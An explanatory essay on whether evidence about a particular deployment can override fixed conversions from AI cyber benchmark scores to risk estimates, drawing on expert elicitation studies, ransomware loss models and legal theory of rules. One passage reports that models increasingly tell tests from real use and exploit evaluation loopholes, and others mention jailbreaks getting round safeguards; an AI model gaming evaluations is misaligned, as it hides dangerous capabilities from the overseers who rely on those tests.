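# Whether case-specific evidence can rebut a fixed conversion from AI benchmark scores to real-world risk

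## What a conversion from benchmark score to risk is, and what it means to rebut one

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. A benchmark score measures test performance, for example that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises. People deciding whether to release a model usually want to know how much harm will follow. A conversion is a rule that turns the score into an estimate or category of real-world risk, for example that an attacker with the model will succeed 35% of the time, up from 25%. The difficulty arises when someone has good evidence that the rule gives the wrong answer for a particular model or deployment.

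Suppose two companies deploy models with the same score on a cyber benchmark. The first allows only security staff whose identity and employer it has checked to use its model, and runs software that blocks misuse. The second opens its model to the public. Must an evaluator assign both the same risk?

A public model isn't necessarily riskier than a restricted one, because companies often block fewer requests from users they have vetted. Anthropic (2026), in the system card (the safety document published with a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available to vetted users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find and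 fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. OpenAI similarly offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to vetted customers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

Anthropic also measured how its safeguards change a benchmark score. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each operation under each user group's safeguards. For users outside the verification programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For users cleared for defensive work such as malware analysis, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. For cleared "red teams", who attack systems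 with permission to find weak points, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. That is close to the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

One model has a score of 0%, 8% or 68%, so the phrase "models with the same score" is ambiguous. Evaluators can score the bare model, which leaves out both safeguards and users, or the model as the company deploys it, which includes the safeguards but still leaves out the users. In Anthropic's test, the deployed model's score rises as the vetting gets stricter, so a conversion that took those scores at face value would rank the vetted red teams as the most dangerous of the three groups. The 0% score may also understate the risk, since someone who knows how to trick a model past its safeguards may get further than the first prompt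 did.

A benchmark score alone leaves out the model's deployment conditions: who can use it, with what tools and safeguards, at what scale and against what defences. Case-specific evidence concerns the particular model or deployment being assessed, rather than models or deployments in general. It includes the first company's vetting records, but not a survey of how well vetting works across the industry.

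Uplift, finally, is the increase in what a person or group can achieve with a model over what they can achieve without it. For the attacker above, it is ten percentage points. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people the model and comparing their results with those of people who work without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count such studies among the most comprehensive evidence available, but they still base their conversions on benchmarks. Uplift studies are expensive, and each covers a particular model, so its result is soon obsolete when the next model arrives. Anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on every new system.

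### How much of the risk a benchmark bears on

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, define risk as harm that arises from a sequence of events, and calculate it as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

For misuse, they split the frequency again into the number of people or groups who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. If harm is measured in dollars, the product is an expected loss in dollars per year.

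A benchmark score can help estimate how much a model raises attackers' success rate, but the added risk also depends on how many attempts use the model. Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $100,000. At a 25% success rate, the expected loss from these 1,000 attempts is $25 million a year. If every group has a model that raises the rate to 35%, the expected loss rises by $10 million, to $35 million. Now suppose the company vets its users so well that attackers can use the model in only ten of the 1,000 attempts. The same ten-percentage-point increase then produces one extra success a year, which adds $100,000 to the expected loss. The added risk is a hundred times smaller, although the score and the conversion from score to success rate are the same.

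The conversion can also underestimate the added loss, because hacking exercises don't measure how many people will take up crime. Suppose a public release draws in 60 new groups who would never have tried without help. There are then 1,300 attempts with a 35% success rate, and the loss is $45.5 million. The model has added $20.5 million of that, about double the first estimate.

A benchmark bears directly on the middle term, the probability of success, and often on only part of it. An attack usually has several steps, all of which must succeed, so this probability is itself a product. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an early exercise in which experts used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, to estimate the probability of success at just one step.

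An evaluator can still estimate the other terms from a score. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts to do this for numbers of attackers and sizes of loss as well as for probabilities. The experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for the quantities than for the probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the experts agreed least on the terms about which the benchmark provided the least information. The quantities also matter to the total, since across the nine attack scenarios in that work, every factor contributed to the added risk and no single factor accounted for most of it.

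Copyright is a useful comparison because the terms other than the benchmark score come from data, not experts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the HarmBench benchmark for the rate at which jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, succeed. It estimates how often people try them from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots, where well-known jailbreak patterns appear in 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries, about 1%. Other sources provide the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, the likelihood that a failure leads to litigation, and the damages. On these figures, even if every such jailbreak succeeded, only about 1% of queries would be successful jailbreaks, and most of those might have nothing to do with copyright.

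In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round a company's safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. Under this assumption, vetting makes no difference, so the two companies in the opening case come out equal. The assumption is reasonable as a worst case, and their general method accounts for a company's protections later, when someone compares the risk with a threshold. But the two companies then come out equal because of the assumption about access, not because of the benchmark.

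### Presumptions

This kind of inference resembles a legal presumption, in which one party proves a basic fact and the court infers a presumed fact from it. For example, a correctly addressed and posted letter counts as delivered unless the addressee shows that it never came. That presumption is rebuttable, which means that it stands until contrary evidence of the required strength appears. It would be conclusive if the court treated the letter as delivered whatever the addressee could show. Drink-driving laws often attach a presumption to a breath-alcohol reading, and the European Union's AI Act attaches one to the computing power used to train a model.

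With a benchmark, the score is the basic fact and the danger is the presumed fact. A fixed conversion works like a conclusive presumption, because evaluators apply it the same way to every case, whatever else they know about the case. A default factor works like a rebuttable presumption, because evaluators use it only until adequate evidence supports a different value. The parallel is loose in one respect, since a letter either came or did not, while a risk figure can move by degrees. A company might persuade a regulator to replace 35% with 30% without coming close to showing that its model is harmless.

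Even a conclusive presumption leaves the basic fact open to dispute. The addressee, for example, can still argue that nobody posted the letter. It therefore matters whether a challenger is disputing the basic fact or the conclusion presumed from it.

### Four targets of a challenge

A company that objects to the risk figure for its model may be claiming that the score was wrong, that the conversion is wrong in general, that the conversion is right on average but wrong in this case, or that the legal consequence should not follow. Each objection needs different evidence and, if it succeeds, leads to a different result.

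The score itself may be wrong. The graders may have made mistakes, or the model may have seen the test questions in its training data and scored too high. A score can also be too low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A regulator has more reason than a company to argue that a score is too low. Whether the score is too high or too low, the remedy is to correct it and apply the same conversion, so someone who wants the conversion to stay fixed can accept the correction without changing their position.

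A general challenge to the conversion disputes the rule for converting scores to risk, without disputing the score itself. Murray and colleagues give an example of evidence that could support such a challenge, in which a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage but consistent year-on-year figures for real harm show no effect. That would be a reason to review the estimates behind the model. If the review changed the conversion, the new version would apply to everyone, including companies that had not challenged the old one.

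In the strict sense, rebutting a conversion with case-specific evidence means arguing that it is right on average but wrong for this case. The challenger accepts the score but argues that this deployment differs from typical ones in a way that matters. Suppose that across ten deployments with the same score the uplift averages ten percentage points, with five deployments at two points and five at eighteen. A company can prove that its uplift is two points without refuting the average, so pointing out that the average is accurate does not answer its objection. If the company wins, its figure changes, but the conversion still applies to the other nine deployments. A regulator could use the same kind of argument to raise a figure, for instance where a model comes with unusually powerful tools or will face weak defences.

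Evidence about one case still depends on some general belief. The first company's vetting records are evidence of lower risk only if vetting of that kind keeps attackers out, so a sceptic can accept that every record is accurate and still reject the inference.

Whether a company is correcting a wrong score or arguing that its case is untypical also depends on which score the rule takes as input. Until the rule specifies this, nobody can tell which objection the company is making. If the conversion uses the bare model's score, 68% is the right input for the public version, and Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts are case-specific evidence against the resulting figure. If the conversion uses the score of the model as deployed, 68% was the wrong input, and Anthropic is correcting the score.

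The last kind of challenger accepts the risk figure but disputes what the law does with it. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software, used the company's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. A challenger could cite that number as a reason to let defenders have a model however dangerous it is. This argument is about benefits, and it could hold even if an attacker's chance of success with the model is as high as the conversion implies. The same number could also support an argument about the risk itself, that systems are harder to break into once their owners have patched them.

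### Three positions

On one view, evaluators should keep the conversion fixed for every deployment, whatever else they know about the case. The two companies with the same score then get the same risk estimate, and the vetting records don't change it.

On a second view, the conversion is a default that good evidence can override. Both companies start with the same figure, and the first keeps it unless it shows that its vetting and safeguards justify a lower one.

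On the remaining view, evaluators should assess each deployment from all the evidence about it, including the benchmark score, without using a general conversion. The two companies then don't start from a shared risk figure, so the first has nothing to rebut.

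## How evaluators calculate risk from benchmark scores

Nobody has records that match AI models' benchmark scores with the damage criminals did using each model, so evaluators who want a conversion ask experts to estimate one. In expert elicitation, a structured procedure that nuclear regulators also use, each expert gives an estimate with reasons, discusses the differences with the others, and then gives a revised estimate. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. The assumptions the organisers give the experts matter as much as the estimates, because those assumptions determine which facts about a single deployment could contradict the result.

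### One step of one attack

SaferAI ran an early pilot of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In its scenario, a crime group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware on the company's systems, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that chance at 25% without AI.

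The experts based their estimates on individual Cybench tasks, not a percentage score. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and the organisers used that time to measure difficulty. They picked five tasks, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the crime group's chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per task, including discussion.

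SaferAI concluded that models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve Cybench's hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. These figures are based on the estimates of few experts, only five of whom gave usable answers for every task. SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question.

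The experts worked in two groups, which started close together and ended far apart:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's final estimates | Group B's final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
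| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems at once, unlike a self-contained exercise, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

For the hardest task, the experts' five answers average 58%, but none falls between 38% and 70%. A regulator could still reasonably use 58%, since someone who thinks either the low group or the high group could be right should settle somewhere in between. However, that figure could be far too high or far too low for every model at once.

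Some of the gap between the groups may come from their separate discussions. The organisers had assigned people to groups by employer, not by opinion. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. Another lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. By the end, one group had three people and the other had two, which is too few to tell how much of the difference would remain if people were regrouped.

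This disagreement concerns what hacking exercises show about crime in general, so facts about a particular deployment can't settle it. If Group B is right, the conversion overstates risk for everyone with a Cybench score, and a company with excellent vetting has no better claim to a correction than one with none.

### From one step to a yearly loss

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method that extends this idea from a single step to the total risk. They applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including a ransomware scenario that illustrates the method.

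Evaluators first choose a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In the ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten experienced people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public web applications. They copy a company's files, encrypt the originals, and demand payment.

Evaluators then split the risk into the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success. They break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its 14 tactics include getting into a system, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another.

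The third step is a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate:

10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are uncertain. For example, the evaluators assume that 30% of victims pay the ransom, but a survey of companies of all sizes found that 56% paid and got their data back. Using the survey's figure would raise the yearly loss by less than a fifth. Outside data also provide a check on the baseline. Scaled up to the number of people the evaluators think work in this kind of crime, their figures imply about $600 million in ransoms a year. The analysis company Chainalysis put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million.

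The next two steps, which add AI to the calculation, have no such check. Evaluators choose a benchmark as the indicator for each factor, and experts then estimate the factor again, assuming that attackers have a model with a given result on that benchmark. Experts are answering the same question as in the pilot, but for every part of the attack.

The final step combines the estimates. For the chance of success, that means multiplying the chances of the individual steps:

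P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Gangs that manage to break in are probably better than average at the later steps, so an expert who forgot the condition would underestimate the probability that those steps succeed.

In an invented example, a gang without AI has a 60% chance of breaking in, a 50% chance of then reaching the important machines, and an 80% chance of then encrypting them, so the attack succeeds 24% of the time. A model raises the chance of breaking in to 75% and the chance of reaching the important machines to 60%, but doesn't help with encryption. The attack now succeeds 36% of the time. Its chance of success has risen by half, although neither step's chance rose by more than a quarter. If the model also lets gangs attack 20% more often, the number of successful attacks rises by 80%.

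Errors also multiply, so an evaluator who overestimates each of five factors by 20% gets an overall estimate about two and a half times too high.

Since the experts are unsure about each number, they also give a lowest and a highest plausible value. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the multiplication many times. Each run picks one expert and draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges. Drawing from one expert at a time keeps related opinions together, since someone who expects a model to help with one step may well expect it to help with others. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

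### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Those nine estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and a process of this kind takes weeks or months of experts' time. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates in the role of five different security specialists. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible ones.

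A human panel and a panel of simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by as much as 70%. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

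The human experts' discussion helps explain why the quantities were so hard to estimate. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, one of the best-known operations, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a model that solves hacking exercises doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can find. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often, since more attacks attract more attention.

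Both panels made mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, although their instructions made clear that it could solve all the easier ones too. One human gave a value one third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same value for every task on a benchmark.

Agreement between the simulated and human panels is weak evidence of accuracy because nobody knows the right answers. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulated panel could imitate nine people. The main attraction of a simulated panel is speed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated panels are cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and reproducible enough for others to audit. An evaluator could give a simulated panel a company's evidence and get a new estimate, which would be impractical with a human panel that needs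 months. But the company could also run the panel itself and try different wordings until it got a number it liked, so somebody would have to fix the wording in advance.

### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought models already helped with writing personalised emails and researching targets. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

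The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state's cyber unit and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

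To see how this can happen, consider the formula they use for the average of an unbounded quantity, with lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline says that a gang makes most likely 200 attacks a year, but possibly as few as 50 or as many as 800. The average is 275. An expert who thinks AI makes no difference might also answer 200, but with a range of 150 to 250. The average is now 200. The expected number of attacks has dropped by more than a quarter although the expert's best guess hasn't moved. (These numbers are invented.)

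In the ransomware scenario, a large improvement in benchmark scores roughly doubles the most likely yearly loss, but the uncertainty at each score level spans a factor of about 100 or 200. Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely loss was $103 million with the best models of October 2025 and $196 million with a model at the top of both benchmarks. The middle 90% of simulated results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the 2025 models and from $30 million to $2.9 billion for the stronger one. The human experts were even more uncertain than the simulated ones.

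Murray and colleagues recommend using the models for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should worry about first, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A regulator who turned these estimates into a fixed conversion would rely on them more heavily than Murray and colleagues do.

### How much of a test result reaches the estimate

The experts estimate risk from only part of what is known about an AI model's performance. In the cyber risk models, evaluators first have to reduce the AI model's results to a single "hardest task", which loses information.

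BountyBench, which Murray and colleagues use alongside Cybench, consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked its tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest). OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's Codex coding tool, found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so in their risk model, Murray and colleagues treat o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

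An evaluator who looks at the individual results has information that the conversion does not use. If the three hard tasks involve the flaws that ransomware gangs exploit most, the real risk may be higher than the conversion estimates from the model's hardest task. If they involve flaws that gangs rarely use, the risk may be lower. Either finding is case-specific evidence in the strict sense, because it shows that this model is unusual for its score.

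Some links between benchmarks and risk are also weak for every model. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two, often rejecting the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model for grading. Neither of the two covers social engineering, which means tricking people. Murray and colleagues link the size of a ransom payment to one of them, Cybench, because they think its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. But they acknowledge that the payment probably doesn't depend heavily on either benchmark.

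### The missing access term

The experts' most important assumption was that attackers can use the model. The SaferAI pilot splits its step into the probability that the group gets access to the model's capabilities and the probability that it succeeds given that access. The organisers asked the experts only about the second. The later cyber models also assume access throughout.

Anyone who wants the overall chance of success has to put access back in:

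P(success) = P(access) × P(success with the model) + P(no access) × P(success without it)

The calculation has to include gangs without the model, because in the pilot's scenario they still succeed 25% of the time. For gangs with a model that solves the hardest of the five tasks, the experts' average estimate is 58%. If a company's vetting and safeguards kept out all but 10% of the gangs that wanted to use the model, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall chance of success would be 10% × 58% + 90% × 25%, or about 28%. The uplift across all gangs would be about three percentage points, compared with 33 for gangs that have the model.

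The vetting records of the first company in the opening example don't contradict the 58%. The experts estimated what would happen if a gang had the model, and the records help show how often a gang would have it. In this respect, the company accepts the conversion and supplies a number that the organisers told the experts to leave out.

Murray and colleagues leave the access term out of their cyber models because safeguards on even the best models were still easy to bypass in 2025, and determined attackers could reach most capabilities. They say the term will matter more as safeguards improve. Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts suggest that the term may already be well below one for some deployments.

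Evidence about access can also go out of date while the company's safeguards stay the same, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, can catch up with closed ones. The strongest open-weight model tested by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short cyber tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated operations. Open models were therefore four to seven months behind the best closed models on these tests.

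Once criminals can download an equally capable model, a company's vetting no longer keeps that capability from them. The company's deployment then adds little risk, with or without vetting. An evaluator therefore needs to decide whether the access term refers to the company's model or to any equally capable model. Vetting records are evidence only about access to the company's own model.

### Conditions already inside the estimate

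Other deployment conditions are harder to separate from the experts' answers. During the SaferAI pilot, participants asked how well defended the target was, how good the average crime group was at using language models, and how long the group had to succeed. The scenario didn't specify these details, and the organisers noticed that participants made slightly different assumptions about them, so each expert's estimate partly reflects those assumptions.

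Suppose an expert answered 70% while imagining a company with ordinary defences. If the real targets have much better defences, that evidence conflicts with the estimate, and 70% is the wrong number for this case. Asking the expert again with the defences spelled out is safer than multiplying the 70% by a discount for strong defences, because the discount would count those defences twice if the expert had already imagined them.

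The same problem arises with tools. Experts in the pilot were told that the crime group could use the model in any way, including as a chatbot or connected to other software. A company that offers only a chatbot could reasonably say that the estimate assumes more access than its users have.

In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues left out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. An evaluator could therefore add evidence about such defences as an extra factor without double counting. To decide whether evidence should be added this way, an evaluator needs the exact question the experts answered, including its assumptions, as well as the resulting table of scores and probabilities.

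### Other starting points

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), as described by Murray and colleagues, estimate risk by starting with the resources an attack requires rather than a benchmark. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI and asked experts which steps consume at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

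Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $10,000, half of it spent on finding a flaw. If AI halves the cost of finding the flaw, the attack costs $7,500. Defenders can use this breakdown to see where AI is helping attackers. The saving also affects how often people attack, which experts working from benchmarks struggled most to estimate. A regulator would still need to estimate how many extra attacks a 25% saving produces. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate likelihoods, which they think apply more easily to risks other than hacking.

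Righetti (2025), and Halstead and Righetti (2025), start with the hypothetical result of an uplift study. They ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Students' performance with a model's help is closer to the harm than the model's own test score, so experts have less to guess. Finding out whether AI produces such an increase requires running the study, as Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did for hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

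Evaluators can also skip the intermediate steps and ask experts to estimate the final risk. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that this would work better than asking about each attack technique. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* takes roughly this approach in biology, with 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The specialists' median estimate for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

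A direct answer avoids multiplying a long chain of uncertain numbers, but it's harder to adapt to a particular case. If a company shows that one step of an attack is impossible with its model, an evaluator with a step-by-step estimate can change that step and recalculate. An evaluator with only the 1.5% can't tell how much of it depends on that step.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters predicted the risk for 2028 under various combinations of AI abilities and safeguards. In such a conversion, evidence that a company has a particular safeguard changes which estimate applies, without overriding the conversion itself.

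### When models outgrow the benchmark

A conversion from benchmark scores to risk stops distinguishing between models once they can solve all the benchmark's tasks. Cybench was approaching that point within months of the pilot. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of its tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that as models solve more of the established hacking benchmarks, it gets harder to tell how capable the strongest ones are and how much real risk their abilities imply.

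Suppose one model is just capable enough to solve every task on a benchmark, and another can also run a complicated attack for a week without help. Both score 100%, so the conversion assigns them the same risk. A developer could keep improving the second model for years without changing its risk estimate.

The estimate for the top of the benchmark doesn't strictly apply to the second model, because the pilot asked experts to assume that the task they were shown was the hardest one the model could solve. The hardest task they saw took the best human team five and a half hours, and Cybench has four tasks that took longer, including one that took 24 hours. For any model that can do more than the experts assumed, their figure is at best a minimum. Evidence that such a model is more dangerous than the figure suggests doesn't rebut their estimate, which was for a weaker model.

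Murray and colleagues try to postpone this problem by choosing benchmarks that current models are far from completing. This also lets them estimate the risk from models that don't exist yet, which an uplift study can't do. But experts must then guess about abilities nobody has seen, and the human panel became more uncertain at higher levels of the benchmark.

Evaluators can move to a harder benchmark when the old one becomes too easy. Irregular tests models on real systems, and in one of its challenges a model combined several flaws in a new way to access private information on a mobile device. Tasks like this would partly address Group B's complaint that exercises are tidier than real attacks. But the old estimates don't apply to the new benchmark, so experts must estimate again what each result means for the number of attackers, each step of the attack and the size of the loss.

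*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) describes a structure that could reduce the work of replacing a benchmark. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one changes the others, and evaluations of AI models inform its separate parts. SaferAI's cyber models have a similar structure. If a benchmark that informs only the break-in step has no harder tasks left, evaluators can replace it and ask experts to re-estimate that step, while keeping their estimates for the rest of the attack. This saves less work when one benchmark informs many factors, as in the ransomware scenario, where all ten depend on either Cybench or BountyBench.

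## The case for a fixed conversion

People who want to keep benchmark conversions fixed think that applying one imperfect rule to everyone gives better results than hearing each company's reasons for an exception. They can hold this view and also admit that the estimates behind the conversions are so uncertain that a company could reasonably ask a regulator to consider its own evidence too.

A fixed conversion makes risk figures comparable across developers. If two developers' models get different figures, their benchmark scores must differ. If each developer could also submit evidence about its own deployment, the figures might differ because one had a larger research team or better lawyers. The comparison is fair only if all developers run the benchmark the same way, either all with safeguards or all without them.

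Under a fixed conversion, developers also know their duties in advance. A developer can run the benchmark on an unfinished model, look up the corresponding risk figure, and plan the release around it. If the regulator weighed all the evidence case by case, the developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision to learn its duties.

A fixed conversion also makes it harder for a developer to persuade a regulator to lower its risk estimate. The developer has the vetting records, misuse logs and failed test results, and the regulator may never learn what it held back. If the regulator accepts no such evidence, selective disclosure can't mislead it. The developer could still try to influence the score, for example by training the model on the test questions. But an independent evaluator can rerun a benchmark with new questions much more easily than it can check a developer's vetting of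 thousands of customers.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. "Don't drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "don't drive unreasonably fast" is a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides much of what a standard requires afterwards.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the standard means for them, and a court then has to work it out again. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth the initial effort if people will use it often.

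In a hypothetical example, a regulator spends $2 million on expert elicitation to create a conversion, and each decision then costs $20,000. Guidance for assessing each deployment separately would cost $200,000 to write, but each decision would then cost $200,000. Both approaches cost $2.2 million after ten decisions. After 40, the conversion has cost $2.8 million and the separate assessments $8.2 million.

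The conversion is worse value if it soon goes out of date. If the benchmark became too easy for models within a year, after the regulator had used the conversion for only five decisions, the conversion would have cost $2.1 million, compared with $1.2 million for separate assessments. This is a realistic concern, because Cybench was getting too easy within months of SaferAI's pilot. A regulator can spread the cost over more decisions by covering more models or sharing the conversion with other regulators.

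Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. Greater compliance helps only if the rule requires the right things. A developer that knows its vetting won't change its risk figure has less reason to pay for it.

A rule can still take the vetting of users into account. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. A speed limit can be different for lorries, wet roads and streets near schools and still be a rule. Similarly, a conversion could have one column of risk figures for models open to the public and another for models restricted to vetted users. The regulator would still apply it in the same way to everyone. The drawback is that experts have to estimate twice as many figures and somebody has to define "vetted".

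### Rules that give the wrong answer

Even a detailed rule is sometimes wrong, but the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why people might have good reason to follow it anyway. A restaurant owner might ban dogs because they disturb the customers, though the ban also keeps out some quiet dogs. If the waiters let in every dog that seems quiet, they are no longer following the ban. They are deciding for themselves which dogs will disturb customers, and every owner will tell them that their dog is quiet.

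The owner may prefer a strict ban because the waiters would make too many mistakes about exceptions. Similarly, a regulator could accept that a conversion is wrong for some companies and still refuse to make exceptions, because it expects to grant too many to the wrong companies.

For example, suppose 100 deployments have the same score, and the conversion greatly overstates the risk of ten. With no exceptions, the regulator gets those ten wrong. Now suppose it hears evidence from all 100 companies. It grants exceptions to eight of the ten deployments that deserve them and refuses 81 of the other 90. It has now wrongly refused two exceptions and wrongly granted nine, making 11 mistakes. The nine wrongly granted exceptions are probably worse than the original ten mistakes, because the regulator has underestimated the risk instead of overestimating it.

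A slightly better regulator would reverse the result. If it turned down 95% of the undeserving companies, it would make six or seven mistakes in total, fewer than ten. Someone who cares much more about underestimated risks than overestimated ones might still prefer the fixed conversion. Schauer's argument depends on how reliable the people granting exceptions are, so it doesn't show that exceptions are always a bad idea.

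### Compute thresholds in California and New York

Two American states already have AI laws with a fixed threshold. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer must publish some basic information when it releases a frontier model. A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessment of each new frontier model.

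New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same two thresholds. The original act also used computing power to define a large developer, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither law's definitions exempt a developer that proves its model is low-risk. New York exempts universities' academic research and Empire AI, a research consortium, but those exemptions depend on who is doing the work. A company can dispute how many operations it used, but if the number is above 10²⁶, evidence that the model is harmless doesn't take it outside the law.

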